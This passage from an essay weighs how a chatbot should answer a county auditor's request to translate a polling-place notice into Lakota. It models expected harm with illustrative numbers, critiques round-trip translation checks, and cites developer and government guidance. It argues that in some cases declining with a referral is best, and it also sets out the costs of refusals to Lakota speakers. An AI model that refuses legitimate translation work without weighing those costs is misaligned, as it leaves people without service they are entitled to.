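A voter with little English could learn that something has changed, recognize the address and ask a relative or call the number. The chatbot has to copy the Lakota sentence from a document the auditor supplies. If it produces the sentence from memory, the auditor cannot tell a verified phrase from an invented one.

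Verified sentences may be hard to find. The US Election Assistance Commission publishes glossaries of nearly 1,300 election terms, but its *Language Access Resources* (2025) lists glossaries for Navajo, Yup'ik and, as an audio file, Apache, and none for Lakota. The old audio ballots may contain useful wording, if the state kept the recordings and the speakers agree to their reuse. An official label doesn't guarantee that a text is in the language named, since the same commission once published a Siberian Yupik form as Yup'ik.

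In the fourth response, the chatbot declines to write Lakota, explains why, and prepares the job for a human translator. It can suggest asking the tribal government or a tribal college. Turtle Talk mentions Oglala Lakota College, Sinte Gleska University and Sitting Bull College as places that teach the language. The auditor should get phone numbers from those institutions' own websites, because a chatbot can invent contact details as easily as words. The English draft for the translator might read:

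- The place where you vote has changed.
- Before, you voted at the school.
- Now you vote at the fire station. The address is 210 Main Street.
- You can vote on Tuesday, June 6, from 7 in the morning until 7 in the evening.
- If you have a question, call the county at 605-555-0142.

This version removes "the polls", an idiom that does not translate well, and makes clear who calls whom, which a Lakota verb has to express. The chatbot could add a note asking which spelling the tribe prefers and whether the translator would also record the notice for radio. All of this work is in English, which chatbots handle well.

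### Comparing the expected harm

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has published an error rate for Lakota notices, and Robertson's finding that even frontier models cannot translate Lakota reliably does not include one. One unit of harm equals the harm of sending no Lakota version of the polling-place notice.

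| Symbol | Meaning | Polling-place notice | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the machine's Lakota has an error that could mislead a reader | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | Chance that someone catches the error before release | 0.1, or 0.3 with a warning | 0, or 0.1 with a warning |
| W | Harm of a wrong notice | 3 | 150 |
| M | Harm of a late or missing notice | 1 | 100 |
| t | Chance that a human translation arrives in time | 0.7 | 0.05 |
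| q | Chance of a misleading error in a notice built from verified phrases | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| s | Share of M that remains when the details stay in English | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Without a Lakota notice, a voter will probably go to the school, where a sign or a poll worker can redirect them. A wrong notice gets a harm of 3 because a voter who trusts it may instead go to some other place, or come on the wrong day, when nobody is there to help.

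For a machine translation, with or without a warning, the expected harm is

p × [(1 − c) × W + c × M]

The formula assumes that an auditor who learns of an error drops the text and sends no Lakota version. The expected harm is q × W + s × M for the partial answer and (1 − t) × M for declining. The expected harm of the plain translation of the polling-place notice is 0.6 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.68.

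| Response | Polling-place notice | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.68 | 90 |
| Translation with a warning | 1.44 | 87 |
| Partial answer from verified phrases | 0.55 | 37.5 |
| Declining, with a referral | 0.30 | 95 |

With these values, declining is best for the polling-place notice, and the partial answer is second. The auditor can also combine the two by posting the partial notice now and replacing it when the full translation arrives. The expected harm is then about 0.27, if the late translation removes any harm left by the English details.

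### Which values change the answer

The result depends heavily on t, the chance that a human translation arrives in time. If t is below 0.45, the partial answer is better than declining. It could be that low if the primary were two days away, or if the auditor read the refusal and sent only the English notice. The referral and the English draft are meant to prevent the second case by leaving the auditor little to do beyond making a phone call.

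The error rate would have to fall a long way before a plain translation became the best choice. With a 70% chance of getting a human translation in time, a plain translation does less harm than declining only if the error rate, p, is below about 11%. If no translator is available, the threshold rises to about 36%. A newer model might have an error rate that low, but the auditor could not know without a test by Lakota speakers.

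The choice also depends heavily on whether a wrong notice is worse than a missing one. Someone who thinks a bad Lakota notice does no more harm than no notice would set both W and M at 1. The plain translation then has an expected harm of 0.6, against 1 for sending nothing, so with no translator available it is better to send the machine's text. Many people probably assume this when they say that something is better than nothing. The assumption is reasonable for text so garbled that readers ignore it, but not for a fluent sentence that names the wrong building.

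Having a Lakota speaker in the office changes the result most. Suppose that colleague corrects 95% of the misleading errors and the notice still goes out on time. The expected harm of the machine draft then falls to 0.6 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.09, the lowest figure of any. The chatbot could ask whether a Lakota speaker will read the notice before the public does. A Lakota teacher who wants a rough draft to correct and an auditor who wants a finished notice may type identical requests, and a single rule for both would serve one of them badly.

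### Why a flood warning is different

For a flood warning, declining is the worst of the four responses, because a translator is unlikely to deliver within the hour and people who hear nothing are already in danger. That danger also brings the harm of a missing warning (M) closer to the harm of a wrong one (W), so W is only one and a half times M here.

The plain translation is slightly better than declining, 90 against 95, but the order reverses if p is above about 63%. Nobody knows the true figure for Lakota, so the comparison gives little support to either option. The partial answer is much better than both, but only if verified sentences for "Flood", "Leave now" and "Go to high ground" already exist. A county could have speakers write and record them before an emergency, as with the phone-alert templates. Yellowknife's evacuation shows the consequences of not preparing them.

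Calling a Lakota speaker can also change the result. If the speaker agrees to read the warning on local radio, t might rise from 0.05 to 0.7, and the expected harm of declining would fall from 95 to 30. People under pressure do not always call someone who speaks the language. Binhua Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, describes the inquest into the death of a two-year-old boy in England. A doctor had used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell the family to go to hospital if the boy struggled to breathe again. The coroner found that the family should have had clear instructions through an appropriate translator.

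### Checks for a sender who cannot read Lakota

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare numbers and names with the English | A changed date, time, address or phone number | Errors in the words around them |
| Run a language-identification program | Text in an unrelated language | Dakota forms mixed into Lakota |
| Search the web for the sentences | Copied text, as in FEMA's Yup'ik documents | New sentences that make no sense |
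| Ask again in a new chat | Guesses that change each time | An error the model always makes |
| Have the text translated back into English | Some large errors | Errors the second translation hides |

The first check, comparing names and numbers with the English, takes a minute and is always worth doing. But it would miss some serious errors. If the English said that the polling place had moved from the school to the fire station and the Lakota reversed the two, every name and number would match, but voters would go to the wrong building.

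Round-trip translation seems to offer more, because the auditor can read the result. It is a weak test if the same chatbot does both translations. Write x for an English notice and y for the Lakota text. When the model translates back, the chance that it produces a given English notice follows Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) is proportional to P(y | x) × P(x)

The first factor on the right is how strongly the model links that Lakota text to that English notice. The model wrote y because this link was strong, whether or not a speaker would agree with it. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a Lakota word for a campfire means "fire station". It uses the word in the notice, then translates it back into English as "fire station". The English looks perfect, but voters read in Lakota that they should go to a campfire.

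The second factor is how likely the English is by itself. Election notices follow a few standard patterns, so a model that can only partly interpret a text about voting and a place will tend to write "Your polling place has moved". If the Lakota verb lacks the marker for "you" and really means "he or she votes there", the model may add "you" because notices normally include it. The back-translation then looks correct even though the Lakota is still wrong.

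Another problem is that if the auditor asks for the back-translation in the same chat, the model can repeat the original English from earlier in the conversation. Opening a new chat prevents this. Using another company's model also reduces the first problem, though both models probably learned Lakota from much the same small body of text.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 machine-written notices are wrong. The back-translation looks fine for 36 of the 40 good notices and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 66 notices that pass, 30 are wrong, or 45%. The check has reduced the chance of a wrong notice from 60% to 45%, and the auditor probably feels much safer than that reduction justifies. If back-translating with a different model lets through the same 36 good notices but only 12 wrong ones, 25% of those that pass are still wrong.

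A failed round trip is more informative than a passed one. In the first version of the example, 30 of the 34 notices that fail are wrong (88%). The auditor can therefore reasonably reject a text because it fails, but should not approve one just because it passes.

A Lakota speaker still needs to review the translation. The Justice Department's *Voting Protections for Language Minority Citizens* tells covered counties to consult members of the language group about accuracy and dialect, and the EAC's *Language Access Program Checklist* (2021) calls on election offices to invite community organizations to review translations. Reviewing a notice this short would take a few minutes, and the county should pay the speaker for that time.

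### Why the voter may never see the warning

In the second response, the warning appears in the chat window, outside the Lakota text. The auditor copies only the Lakota into the county's template, so the printed notice doesn't include the warning. A colleague formats the page, a print shop copies it, and someone posts it on the school door, but only the auditor knows that the text is unchecked. Voters have more reason to trust the notice than the auditor had, because it now carries the county's name and seal.

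A warning from the translation system would be the only one many officials get. Binhua Wang cites a 2024 survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, in which at least a third had used machine translation at work. Workplace training had never covered it for 72% of respondents, although 15% said their employer recommended it. Most users relied on openly available websites, and more than half used their own devices, so their employers may not know which notices a machine translated.

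Unchecked translations have reached the public even in languages with many readers nearby. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian government tweeted a line in Chinese that was supposed to mean "Information in your language". According to Wang, it read something like "Use your language supplied information".

The auditor could print the warning on the notice, but would have to choose a language for it. The voters who most need the Lakota text may not be able to read an English warning. A Lakota warning from the same chatbot might also be wrong, and any speaker who could check it could check the notice too. The Weather Service can put a disclaimer in the reader's language under its translations because the wording is fixed and a person can verify it once.

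A chatbot can make the warning harder to lose by putting it inside the text. If every second line of the draft read "UNCHECKED DRAFT: A LAKOTA SPEAKER MUST READ THIS FIRST", the auditor would have to delete each one by hand. This probably makes someone more likely to look for a reviewer, but an auditor in a hurry could still delete the lines.

### The case for answering and the case for holding back

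The history of Lakota voting access supports people who object to refusals. Lakota voters have already lost the audio ballot and the federal guarantee of an interpreter. After the Supreme Court's 2013 decision, ICT, a Native news organization, wrote that Native voters in South Dakota who want equal access must request it, pay for it or go to court. A chatbot that produces Spanish notices on demand but refuses to produce Lakota ones adds another service that Lakota speakers don't get. Tereshchenko and colleagues also describe refusals as an ethical concern for language equity and access. Since no federal law requires the auditor to send a Lakota notice, the auditor may well give up after a refusal.

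Besides giving information, a Lakota notice shows elders, some of whom went to schools that punished them for speaking Lakota, that the county expects them to vote. In 2011, Killer advised erring on the side of caution and not assuming that nobody speaks the language.

However, a false notice is a poor way to include Lakota speakers. The Justice Department's guide for election officials warns that bad translations can mislead voters and embarrass local officials. People with the least English are at risk, because everyone else can check the notice against the English one beside it. A notice full of errors could also look like mockery, as the FEMA documents did to some Alaskans. And county officials who have posted a Lakota notice may feel that they have done their part and stop looking for a bilingual poll worker, who could also have answered questions.

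The damage to the language is harder to put into the formula. Pine and the two language organizations warn that false information does disproportionate harm to languages with few fluent speakers. A learner who sees an invented term under a county seal has good reason to adopt it, and there may be no fluent speaker around to object. One notice does very little of this harm, but a chatbot gives much the same answer to every county that asks. Its developer is therefore choosing for all of them, which is a reason to set W higher than a single auditor would.

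The objection that refusing to translate shuts speakers out is much weaker if the chatbot also provides a draft, a list of places to ask and a partial notice. The main remaining problem is that the referral works only if a translator answers. Tribal language programs have few fluent speakers, who already have classes to teach, and many requests from county offices could burden them. Counties could reduce that burden by paying properly and by asking once for a reusable set of election sentences, with the tribe deciding who may keep and use them.

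Many elders learned to speak Lakota long before their schools taught anyone to write it, so a radio announcement by a Lakota speaker may reach more of them than a written notice on a door. This makes even a perfect version of the translation the auditor asked for less useful, and it suggests that a good answer from the chatbot would mention radio.

### Rules on admitting uncertainty

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and is not a safe default. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make clear where it is falling short and not quietly deliver something worse. These rules exclude the plain translation in the auditor's case, assuming the model knows that its Lakota is weak. They allow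 the other three responses, and the constitution leaves Claude to choose among them by weighing the benefits against the harms, including harm to people outside the conversation, such as the voters.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, goes further by ranking the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If the Lakota is wrong 60% of the time, a translation with a warning has a 40% chance of the second-best outcome and a 60% chance of the fourth, while declining always gives the third. The ranking does not show how far apart the outcomes are, so it cannot settle whether that gamble is worth taking, but it supports the same conclusion as the figures in the table.

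OpenAI also wants its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take more care when the stakes are high. Under both companies' rules, the model tells the person in the conversation that it is uncertain, so the auditor would know but the voter at the school door would not. To protect the voter, a developer would have to add something, such as having the model ask where the text will go.

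Guidance for translators and public bodies focuses on human review. Wang quotes two British professional bodies, the Institute of Translation and Interpreting and the Chartered Institute of Linguists, as saying of machine translation that "no public authority should contemplate its routine use, without human oversight". They were writing about English and the major European languages, so the argument is stronger for Lakota. The Center for Civic Design's *Making sure the translation is right*, a guide to reviewing machine-translated election text, warns that the output is likely to be much less accurate in less common languages. Translation systems may have little election text in those languages to learn from, and no oral language at all.

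The Justice Department's July 2025 instructions favor AI translation, although the National Immigration Law Center argues in *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights Law* (2025) that civil rights duties remain. A stricter 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services requires health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of text that is critical to a patient's rights or benefits. The rule does not cover election offices. If it did, the auditor's notice would need that review before it went on the door, and the tribe would be the best place to find a qualified translator.
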